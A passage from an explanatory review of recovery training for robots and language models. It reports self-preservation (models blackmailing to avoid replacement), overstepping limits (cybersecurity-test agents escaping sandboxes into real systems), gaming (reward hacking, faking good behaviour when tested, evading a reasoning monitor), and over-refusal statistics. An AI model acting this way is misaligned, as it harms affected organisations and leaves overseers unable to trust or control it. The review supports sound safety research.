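The instruction data also appears to have included recovery examples like those Qi and colleagues devised, even for the models without verdicts. If so, those examples did little to protect a small model that had much else to learn. The 64.2 percent figure suggests that the Llama-2 result may not hold everywhere.

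Li, Tang and colleagues also asked whether removing harmful text from pretraining would make recovery unnecessary. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which the only forbidden knowledge was which drug to use to cause harm. A model that was never told this could still infer it from harmless facts about side effects, and did so in 30.6 percent of prefill attacks. Removing those facts as well made the model safe but reduced its accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. With verdicts, the attacks succeeded 7.6 percent of the time and accuracy was 75.0 percent. Removing only the harmful text therefore did not prevent harmful answers, much as training a robot only on error-free demonstrations does not keep it on course.

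This protection depends on who controls the model. When the provider mixed a few of its own examples into any further training and prompted the model to begin with a verdict, the model gave harmful answers 7.0 percent of the time after deliberately harmful training. Without those two measures, which nobody can enforce once a model is public, it did so 79.5 percent of the time. The method also teaches the model to stop rather than correct its answer, so it covers only part of what recovery usually involves.

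### Refusing too much

This training harms ordinary performance mainly through over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests. If every training example ends in refusal, the easiest way for a model to do well is to refuse everything. Even a small increase in over-refusal can matter. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, refusing an extra 1 percent of the harmless ones adds about ten needless refusals for every harmful request.

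Developers limit this by mixing in benign examples, often far more of them than safety examples. Zhang, Chi and colleagues used about nine general examples for each safety example. An even split had made their models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

But the kind of benign example also matters. A model can remain good at writing emails while refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, because the question contains the word "kill". Tests such as XSTest measure such refusals with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A general test of helpfulness, like the one Qi and colleagues used, could easily miss them.

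Even including such requests may not be enough. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without prefills had the same 1,000 harmless but suspicious-looking requests in its training data as the RECAP model, yet its XSTest score fell from 90.4 to 78.0 percent. RECAP avoided the loss by starting the responses to some of the harmless requests with needlessly cautious reasoning, which also trained the model to recover from unjustified refusals. The problem does not affect every model, since a larger one did equally well with and without prefills.

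The evidence from Zhou and colleagues is also mixed. On a harder set of harmless requests, their 8-billion-parameter RECAP model scored 67.0 percent for helpfulness, close to the original model's 67.6, while SARA reached 91.2. STAR-1, which trained the model only on its own safety examples, lowered the score to 49.9. In Li, Tang and colleagues' study, the model with verdicts was helpful on 96.0 percent of 300 ordinary requests, versus 93.7 percent for the model without them. Recovery training evidently need not cause over-refusal, but developers need to test for it separately.

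### Training on cases and training on reasons

A model that has practised on one kind of near-miss may learn something general, or it may only learn to recognise the exercise. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using tests that gave an AI agent a strong goal and an opportunity to pursue it unethically. In one test, the agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of trials across three such tests.

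The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15 percent. They then generated new transcripts under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant's actions were just as acceptable as before, but it also explained the values behind them. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3 percent, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent.

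Training on cases like the test improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so the better score was misleading. The test had also become less useful for detecting the underlying problem. The same can happen when models recognise that they are being tested.

Training on a different dataset of only 3 million tokens worked as well on the original test and better on a broader assessment. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant has no tools and is not tempted to do wrong itself. The quality of the explanations was crucial. When the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

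Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. The stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These experiments bear on staged failures only indirectly. In the training transcripts, the assistant declined the chance to misbehave from the start, so the transcripts taught avoidance. Nobody compared them with transcripts in which the assistant began to misbehave and then stopped. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two classes of Claude model and do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

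RECAP's results are more encouraging about generalisation, since practice with bad reasoning helped against several unfamiliar attacks. But in all those cases, the model still had to recognise an obviously harmful subject. In the agent tests, it had to notice that an action was wrong in a new situation, where a memorised response is less likely to fit. For such failures, adding the reasons for turning back seems a better use of effort than adding thousands of similar cases.

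### When the mistake is an action

Almost all the evidence for recovery in language models concerns what they write. None of these experiments trained an agent to repair something it had already done. Kutasov and colleagues' tests involve tools, but they measure whether the agent takes a harmful action, not what it does afterwards.

A reset marker can delete an unread paragraph, but it can't unsend an email or restore a customer's deleted records. An agent that has deleted the wrong records can't fix the mistake just by refusing to continue. It has to stop, find out what it changed, restore what it can and tell the person in charge.

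Recovery skills learned from conversations may not transfer to tasks that involve tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's safety training had failed to prepare it for acting with tools because nearly all of that training was ordinary chat. When the training conversations included tool descriptions and more varied instructions, behaviour on the agent tests improved faster, even though the conversations never required the tools.

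Mistaken actions can also be harder to notice than unsafe text. A command that deletes the wrong folder, for example, looks much like one that deletes the right folder. Zhang, Chi and colleagues caution that unsafe text is often easy to identify once it is written, but factual errors and faulty reasoning may not be.

Developers could stage these failures in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system. They could save the system just after an agent's mistake, reload it as often as necessary, and reward the agent for both the final state of the files and an accurate report of what happened. Files are easy to restore, so an agent trained this way would also need examples in which the mistake is irreversible and it can only report it and limit the damage.

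## Keeping the learner from copying the mistake

A recording of a near-miss contains a mistake as well as its repair, and plain behaviour cloning trains the learner to imitate both. To prevent this, the driver in Pomerleau's setup would have had to switch learning off by hand during every swerve. Software can now exclude the mistake from training after the recording ends, and developers can also choose how much of it the learner sees.

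### Six ways to use eight steps

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup and put it on a shelf, and the operator stages a miss. In steps 1 to 3, the gripper goes too far left, closes on air and starts to rise. In steps 4 and 5, it opens and backs away. In steps 6 to 8, it approaches again, grasps the cup and lifts it. Behaviour cloning adds up a penalty ℓ for each step, which is larger the less probability the policy gave to the recorded action:

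total loss = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w₈ℓ₈.

In plain cloning every weight w is 1, so three of the eight terms train the policy to miss the cup.

| Method | Steps 1–3, mistake | Steps 4–5, recovery | Steps 6–8, ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | Weight 1 | Weight 1 | Weight 1 |
| Cutting | Removed from the recording | Weight 1 | Weight 1 |
| Loss mask | Weight 0, but still visible as history | Weight 1 | Weight 1 |
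| Weighting by value | Low weight | High weight | Medium or high weight |
| Marking the mistake afterwards | Weight 1 or 0, then a marker that it was wrong | Weight 1 | Weight 1 |
| Conditioning on quality | Weight 1, with "bad" in the input | Weight 1, with "good" in the input | Weight 1, with "good" in the input |

Cutting out the mistake and masking it have the same effect on a policy that sees only the current camera image, but they differ if the policy remembers earlier steps. After a cut, the recording seems to begin with a closed gripper beside a cup, whereas a robot that has just missed will have the miss in its memory. A loss mask excludes the mistake from the training targets but keeps it as context, so the policy practises recovering with the same kind of memory it will have in use.

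Both methods need an accurate boundary between the mistake and the recovery. If the mask ends one step early, the policy learns the last part of the miss, and if it ends one step late, it hides half of a two-step recovery. A mask also doesn't discourage a mistake that the policy already tends to make.

### Masking an agent's errors

Loss masks are routine in training language-model agents, mostly to keep the agents from learning to imitate their tools' output. A recording of an agent's work mixes its own words with whatever its tools returned. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training such models, advises masking everything the agent didn't write, because the agent may otherwise learn to make up search results instead of running the search.

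*SWE-Lego* (2026) applied masks to the agent's own errors. Its training data was about 18,000 recordings of a large model working on software bugs, often with some invalid commands. Software detected error messages and masked the action that caused each one. It left errors from running tests or reproducing a bug unmasked, since provoking those errors is part of fixing bugs. On a standard set of real software problems, masking raised the success rate from 40.2 to 42.2 percent for a small model and from 50.4 to 52.6 percent for a larger one. These gains are modest, but the result is somewhat more convincing because both models improved.

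Some mistakes don't trigger an error message. An edit to the wrong file may run normally, and the model will learn to imitate it. *Agentic-R1* (2025) describes a broader mask, which covers both code that fails to run and the reasoning before a solution turns from wrong to right.

Masked errors also remain in the learner's context. *CLEANER* (2026) treats this as a problem because failed code in the history becomes part of the input for every later step. But an agent that has never seen failed code in its history will be unprepared when its own code fails.

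### Telling the policy how good each action was

Masking discards anything the policy could learn from the mistake. Advantage conditioning keeps the mistake and, during training, gives the policy a label for each action showing whether it turned out better or worse than expected. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it in *π∗0.6* to train a robot model at the company Physical Intelligence.

A separate network, the value function, looks at the scene and predicts how many steps remain until success. In simplified form, the advantage of a few actions is

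advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected after.

In the cup example, suppose 40 steps remain at the start and 45 remain after the three-step miss. The miss's advantage is 40 − 3 − 45 = −8. If backing away takes two steps and leaves 41, its advantage is 45 − 2 − 41 = +2.

The policy's input includes "Advantage: positive" just before the action when the advantage is above a threshold chosen for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy imitates all eight steps, but it learns the miss as an example of a negative action. When the robot is deployed, the input always includes "Advantage: positive".

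Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This protects recoveries that look like lost progress, but it also labels clumsy corrections as good, and the team acknowledges that even experts' corrections vary in quality. They also mark every demonstration as positive in the first round of training on a new task, so a deliberate miss inside a demonstration would count as a good action unless someone labelled it separately.

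The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. Training on the robots' own runs and on human corrections more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90 percent on every task except varied laundry, and one system made espresso for 13 hours straight.

In a narrower test, the team tried to eliminate one mistake, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. They laid out the shirt in a way that often led to this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97 percent of the time.

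Amin and colleagues also compared conditioning with weighting, the approach used in the T-shirt-lifting experiment. With the same robot data, the weighted policy reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly than the conditioned one. They argue that weighting effectively throws away much of the data. However, the comparison covers only one laundry task, and part of the gap may be because the weighted policy started from a model trained without advantage labels.

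### Showing a value function where the retry began

Weighting and conditioning both depend on a value function that assigns a lower value to the mistake. Many value functions are trained to predict progress through a recording, so a frame halfway through a successful run has a target of 0.5. If the gripper misses the cup at that point, the next frame still has a slightly higher target. The function can learn that the miss was bad only through comparison with other recordings.

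In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an annotator add one mark to each retry, at the moment when the correction begins. Training compares pairs of moments and penalises the value function unless the value falls towards that mark and rises after it. Outside retries, the function still learns from overall progress.

The team used the resulting values to weight behaviour cloning. If r is the change in value over a short stretch of actions, and μ and s are the average and standard deviation of such changes in the dataset, the weight is approximately

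w = (r − μ + 2s) / 4s, limited to between 0 and 1.

Suppose μ and s are both 0.02. A miss that lowers the value by 0.02 gets a weight of 0, an average stretch of work gets 0.5, and a recovery that raises the value by 0.04 gets 0.75, so the policy learns more from the recovery than from ordinary work.

The value function for each task needed only 30 annotated recordings. The team used it to train policies on a larger set of mixed-quality demonstrations, then ran 20 trials per task on a real robot.

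| Task | Plain cloning | Weights from progress alone | Weights from retry marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |

The gains over progress alone are three or four successes per task. Any one of them could be chance, but the combined total of 64 successes out of 80, against 50, is fairly convincing. The weights also changed as intended, with bad actions averaging 0.11, compared with 0.54 when the values came from progress alone.

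Qin and colleagues call the middle method RECAP-BC, after the robot-training method behind π∗0.6. It borrows only that method's value function, so the experiment does not compare retry marks with advantage conditioning. A developer could use both. The main weakness of retry marks is the assumption that every correction helps. If an operator's first correction makes things worse, training will still raise its value.

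### Mistakes in mathematical solutions

A model can sometimes imitate the mistakes and still improve. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on artificial school-level word problems. The arithmetic was deliberately easy, and the hard part was working out quantities in the right order. The most common mistake was starting to calculate a quantity before the values it depended on were known.

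The team inserted false starts of this kind into correct solutions, following each with a marker meaning "go back" and then a valid step. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so including more mistakes left room for fewer problems. The table gives average accuracy across the team's tests.

| Chance of a false start at each step | Mistakes imitated | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | – |
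| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Masking made little difference, probably because the false starts varied so much. If a 20 percent chance of error is spread over eight wrong quantities, each has a probability of only 2.5 percent, so a model that favours likely continuations will rarely produce any of them. With false starts at 20 percent of steps, the unmasked model made fewer than 0.3 retries per problem. A robot operator who always closes the gripper just short of the shirt gives the policy a much more consistent mistake to copy, so masking may matter more in that case.

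Masking did matter when the team added the mistakes later, by fine-tuning a small number of parameters in a model pretrained on clean solutions. With the fewest parameters fine-tuned, accuracy was 85.2 percent without a mask and 90.5 percent with one, both below the original 91.8. Fine-tuning more parameters closed most of the gap between masked and unmasked training. Updating the whole model, on as much text as in the original pretraining, raised accuracy to 96.9 percent with or without a mask. Ye and colleagues concluded that pretraining data should include corrected mistakes.

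In the same study, detecting mistakes was easier than fixing them. With a small addition, the model trained on error-free data could detect errors with 99 percent accuracy. But having the model try again whenever it detected an error raised accuracy on one hard set of problems only from 78 to 80 percent, while pretraining on corrected mistakes raised it to about 95 percent.

### Planted errors and a model's own

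Later results with invented mistakes are less encouraging. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on four-digit multiplication and simple sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The researchers masked the loss on the errors so that the models weren't trained to produce them.

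Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five percentage points. On sudoku, two models gained about ten points and the third gained nothing. The models had learned to fix planted errors much better than natural ones, which the team collected from models trained on clean solutions. One model flagged 94 percent of planted sudoku errors but only 8 percent of natural ones. On multiplication, it corrected 99 percent of planted errors and 40 percent of natural ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again.

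The team's generator for planted errors could reproduce the exact wrong step for at least 95 percent of natural multiplication errors in a sample. But it placed errors at random, while a model's natural errors occur where it assigns the wrong answer a high probability. This supports and extends Hu and colleagues' doubts about staged failures, since even a perfect copy of a natural mistake may teach little if it occurs in the wrong place.

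An alternative is to use the model's own failures. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt mathematics problems, kept the attempts that reached a wrong answer and cut each one off halfway. The model then continued each one five times. Continuations that reached the right answer became training data, with the first half of the failed attempt masked.

The team compared recovery training with training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 37.5 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition after recovery training, and 34.7 percent after training on ordinary solutions. On another mathematics test, it scored 47.8 and 46.7 percent. The 14-billion-parameter model also did better with recovery training on every test, though often by less than a point. Some of the failed first halves may have contained no error,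 since a solution can go wrong later, so some of the recordings may not show a recovery.

Wu and colleagues' result therefore does not rule out teaching correction through imitation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on recorded errors and corrections led to a 76 percent reduction in models' failure to correct mistakes in their own answers. Ye and colleagues may have succeeded with planted mistakes partly because they used far more training, or because planted and natural mistakes are more alike in their task.

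### When a mistake becomes evidence

A mask keeps the learner from imitating a recorded mistake, but in use the learner still sees its own mistakes and may draw the wrong conclusion from them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this problem self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

One example is a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows which machine is best chooses it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A learner studies recordings of this expert but has to play without knowing which machine is best.

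If an expert chooses machine 3, the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20 to 60 percent. A learner's guess should not change that probability, but a model trained to predict recordings treats the two choices alike. Suppose the learner guesses machine 3 and the machine pays nothing. The probability that machine 3 is best should fall from 20 to about 8 percent, but a learner that mistakes its guess for evidence ends up at 33 percent, higher than before it played. In one simulated game, such a learner chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds.

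In mathematical terms, the learner should update its belief about a hidden fact θ, after its own action a and the outcome o, by

P(θ | own action, outcome) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The deluded learner also multiplies by P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen that action. The error disappears if the learner can observe everything the expert knew. For cases where it can't, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act while an informed expert supplies the right action at each step. They regarded avoiding the error from recordings alone as an open problem. DAgger collects the same kind of expert labels.

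The hidden fact in this example concerns the task, but a hidden fact can also concern the demonstrator, such as their intentions or, by extension, their skill. Suppose 90 percent of recordings come from careful people who err at 1 percent of steps, and the rest from careless people who err at 30 percent. A model that predicts these recordings starts by predicting about a 4 percent chance of error at each step. After one error, the person is more likely to be careless than careful, so the predicted chance rises to 23 percent. A policy with a memory could similarly learn that operators who stage one miss often stage another. Noise injection largely avoids this problem because a random disturbance carries no information about the driver, and the labels are the driver's intended actions.

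*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models. The models kept a running total while looking up numbers in a list. The researchers edited the earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models got the next answer wrong. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of errors.

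Sinha and colleagues describe this as a drift towards a "personality that makes errors". Their experiment doesn't show whether the models inferred anything about character or just continued a pattern, but either would cause the same trouble. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards success instead of likely continuations, or because they worked out each answer without referring to the earlier ones. For other models, deleting the history also helped, since it removes the mistakes during use.

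### Bad behaviour that spreads

A model trained on bad behaviour can also misbehave in situations unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

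The effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broader misalignment did not appear. The assistant still wrote insecure code, but it was no longer betraying the user by doing so.

Inoculation prompting uses this deliberately. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or says it is acceptable, then remove it afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this method in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research and to fake good behaviour. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, although they still learned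 to cheat.

Inoculation, like the "Advantage: negative" label, ties bad behaviour to a cue that developers later leave out. The risk is that something like the cue appears in use and brings the behaviour back. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that was misaligned only when a request contained a particular trigger and otherwise seemed normal. For red-team transcripts, masking the harmful words is probably the better first choice, because the model never practises writing them. Inoculation is more useful when nobody can say exactly which parts are bad, or when the model produces the bad behaviour itself during reinforcement learning.

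### Good behaviour only in staged scenes

A model trained on staged near-misses could also learn to behave well only when a scene looks staged. ALVINN's smeared pixels gave away the right steering direction, and an invented company or a conveniently placed secret may similarly show a language model that it is being tested.

Anthropic measured how behaviour varied with this belief in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The belief may not have caused the whole difference, because a model that has already decided against blackmail might also be more likely to call the scene a test.

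Apollo Research and OpenAI found stronger evidence of cause and effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception, and its rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert misbehaviour fell when the researchers increased this awareness and rose when they reduced it, so they could not rule out that the awareness explained part of the improvement.

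Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises some of them. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of its tests, and misbehaves in 1 percent of those but in 10 percent of situations it takes to be real. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2.8 percent, while its rate in ordinary use could be 10 percent.

Counting how often models mention being tested does not solve this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports such remarks in about 13 percent of transcripts from automated audits. When researchers suppressed the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests, misbehaviour increased in some cases.

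Good behaviour can also stay confined to staged scenes simply because the training covered little else, as when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on close copies of a test. Developers can check for either problem by testing the learner in scenes built by a different method or recreated from real use. For a robot, trials from a normal start provide part of this check.

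## Danger, labour and the choice of method

Masks and labels can keep a learner from copying a recorded mistake, but making the recording still takes working time, and some methods also put equipment or bystanders at risk.

### How many recoveries an hour of work produces

In Ge and colleagues' four tabletop tasks, an operator recorded an average of 62 ordinary robot demonstrations or 49 staged recoveries an hour. Each demonstration took about 58 seconds and each recovery about 73, including setting up, resetting and discarded attempts. Staging a failure therefore added only about a quarter to the time, so Pomerleau's complaint that deliberate swerves would be slow does not apply to tabletop work.

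People using their own hands recorded 516.5 recoveries an hour, or about one every seven seconds. That was slightly faster than recording complete successes by hand (504.3 an hour), probably because a recovery clip shows only the correction. At these rates, the team's full mixture for one task (50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries) takes about 2.4 hours to record. The team does not list time for annotation, so the total is probably somewhat higher.

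A simulator can be faster still. For FailPoint-X, one person spent 5.4 hours marking failures and 14.0 hours at the controls. Li and colleagues logged 2,823 attempts and accepted 2,400. Marking and control time together came to 29 seconds per accepted recovery, less than half the time needed on the real robot. This figure leaves out all other collection time, which biases the comparison towards the simulator. However, it includes time spent marking failures for testing, which made up more than half of those marked and produced no recoveries.

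The operator demonstrating recoveries in FailPoint-X succeeded in 88.8 percent of attempts. Obtaining ten accepted recoveries from one failure took 11.65 attempts on average and 24 in the worst case. Collection for a hard version of the wine-bottle task stopped after the operator twice ran out of time from the same starting point. Training on recoveries had not helped the policy with this task either.

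Most unsuccessful attempts ended because the operator chose to stop, and only four reached the 90-second limit. When a grasp is going wrong in a simulator, the operator can reload and try again, unlike a driver halfway through a bad swerve. The 88.8 percent success rate may therefore understate how often operators would have succeeded if they had continued the attempt.

Takeovers require a different kind of labour, because the operator spends much of the time watching. Supervising several robots at once reduces the labour per robot. In Recova, one operator supervised four robots and controlled them for 11 percent of their combined time, or 44 percent of the operator's own time. If a second robot fails, the operator will often be busy with the first. The second robot then has to wait, which a robot arm can usually do by holding still but a car in traffic cannot.

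### Reaction time on the road

How dangerous a swerve is depends largely on how far the car travels before anyone corrects it. If the car points slightly away from the direction of its lane, then

sideways drift = speed × delay × sin(angle).

Suppose the angle is two degrees and the driver takes one second to respond, as in the recorded example of steering noise. At four miles an hour, the speed people drove ALVINN's van during training, the car drifts about 6 centimetres. At 60 miles an hour it drifts 94 centimetres, enough to bring a 1.8-metre-wide car from the centre of a 3.7-metre lane to its edge. If someone supervising a self-driving car takes two seconds, because they first have to notice the problem, the car drifts 1.9 metres and is partly in the next lane.

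A driver who stages a swerve knows when it will start and can wait for an empty stretch of road, so staging is safer than an unexpected takeover at the same speed and angle. But staging also creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Other drivers don't know the swerve is coming and may brake or swerve in response.

A closed course keeps these people away, but it also removes the traffic involved in near-misses from which the learner might need to recover. Software can replace some of that traffic with simulated obstacles, as in Kelly and colleagues' tests. The person at the wheel can still be hurt, because speed and road edges remain dangerous.

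In FailPoint-X, the operator started from saved moments, so reaction time was not a problem. This is a strong reason to use a simulator for any driving near-miss that develops faster than a person can respond.

### When crashing is cheap

Damage to equipment matters less if the equipment is cheap and nobody is nearby. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) crashed a small drone 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flying. Each time, the drone flew in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point. The team considered the cost of serious damage negligible because the hulls protecting the rotors were cheap and easy to replace.

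The team chose not to have a person crash the drone by hand, because human intuition would have biased the choice of collisions. Hu and colleagues later raised a similar objection to staged failures. Random flight avoids this bias, but only by chance does it produce the mistakes the drone itself tends to make. So in a second stage, the team let the trained policy fly and collected the collisions it caused.

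Software labelled the early part of each flight as safe for flying straight ahead and the last part as unsafe, and a network learned to tell the two apart without anyone demonstrating a recovery. When the network classified the way ahead as unsafe, the drone turned. In five of six test environments, it flew roughly three to nine times as far before a collision as a system that estimated depth from images, and in the sixth it flew about twice as far. Each result is an average of only five flights, and two of the environments had also appeared in training.

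The drone learned to avoid obstacles by crashing, so nobody had to show it how to recover from a mistake. This method is useful when failures cost little but recovery is difficult. Doing the same with a full-sized car would be very expensive, even on an empty track.

### Distress among red-teamers

With language models, the people at risk include those who write or read the harmful text. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming has its own psychological hazards. A content moderator mostly looks at material others have made, whereas a red-teamer plays a malicious role and prompts the model to produce harmful content. The paper cites earlier research and press accounts in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

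These conversations may be stressful for red-teamers even though they know that no one gets hurt. As evidence, Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants knew the learner was not real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. The response was weaker, though still measurable, when the learner communicated only by text.

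We don't know how common lasting distress is among red-teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on this. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who worked with online content and interviewed 22, but only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) suggests that content moderation may put some workers at greater risk of mental health problems and recommends extending protections to red-teamers. It does not establish that the work causes these problems, because nobody assessed the workers before they started.

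Participants in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) generally gave positive feedback about the work, although people who find such tasks upsetting may be less likely to continue with them. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues asked 20 students and graduates of less prestigious South Korean universities to draw out a model's prejudices about people like themselves. The participants' experience of discrimination helped them find biases, and the work strengthened their sense of agency, but it also caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group.

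These sessions lasted at most two and a half hours, so they can't show the effect of months of such work. The researchers also screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and turned away seven. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the results probably understate the risk to an unscreened workforce.

Employers can reduce the pressure by paying for time instead of setting quotas and by alternating harmful material with milder tasks, as the 2022 study did or recommended. They can also ask people for a smaller amount of harmful text. Qi and colleagues needed only a few hundred safety examples, and a model can write the bad openings, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment. People can then concentrate on harms that automated checks miss, though those subtle harms may affect them most personally.

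### Staged hazards need containment

An agent that practises in a dangerous scenario needs an environment it cannot leave. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of environments meant to be isolated. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, but a sandbox for staged failures would rely on the same kind of isolation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running with reduced safeguards broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Agents had first reached the internet without permission on May 26, while the models were still training. One team noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. They closed some of the gaps and testing resumed.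 An alert on July 19, 54 days after the first unauthorised access, led to the discovery of the wider intrusion.

The tests contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed over an unauthorised channel. OpenAI names "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one cause. A staged failure can have the same flaw if the designers never check that recovery is possible. The agent should be able to report that it cannot finish, and its training should not treat that report as worse than breaking the rules.

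Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of 141,006 runs, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left it available. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

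At first, Anthropic described these incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models seemed to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew its confident claims about what the models believed. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed one model's run with stronger signs that the environment was real, its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

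A particular risk of staging hazards for language models is that an agent that has practised on many fictional companies may treat a real one as fictional. A prompt that calls everything a simulation makes this more likely. The instructions should state which systems the agent may touch, but the agent has to be isolated from all other systems in case it ignores them.

One of Anthropic's models stopped an attack after realising that its target was real, but when researchers restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most cases. A single recorded recovery is therefore weak evidence that an agent can recover reliably. Restarting the agent many times from the same point is a better test.

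Monitoring also has to keep up with the agent. Anthropic thinks checking every route to the internet in advance and watching the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. In later tests, its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. A separate monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

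Keeping transcripts of such failures is also risky because they may contain working attack methods or private data, and developers cannot simply delete the harmful part if a learner has to practise recovering from it. Anthropic released one transcript publicly but initially withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Deleting all the records would make past incidents harder to discover. The fourth incident, from January, came to light in August because the records still existed. Developers can keep such records under restricted access, separate from ordinary training data.

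*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU could open formal investigations as early as December and that the companies could be fined up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

### The cost of one usable recovery

A simple formula combines labour with danger:

cost per accepted recovery = (labour per attempt + chance of an accident × damage) ÷ share of attempts accepted.

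The table compares a tabletop recovery with a deliberate swerve in a car. The 85 percent is the share of attempts accepted in FailPoint-X. All other inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

| | Tabletop recovery | Swerve on a public road | Swerve on a closed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time per attempt | 1 person, 1 minute | 2 people, 3 minutes | 2 people, 3 minutes |
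| Labour at $36 an hour each | $0.60 | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| Track hire at $200 an hour | – | – | $10.00 |
| Chance of an accident | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Damage per accident | $100 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected damage per attempt | $0.20 | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| Share accepted | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Cost per accepted recovery | $0.94 | $16.00 | $17.18 |

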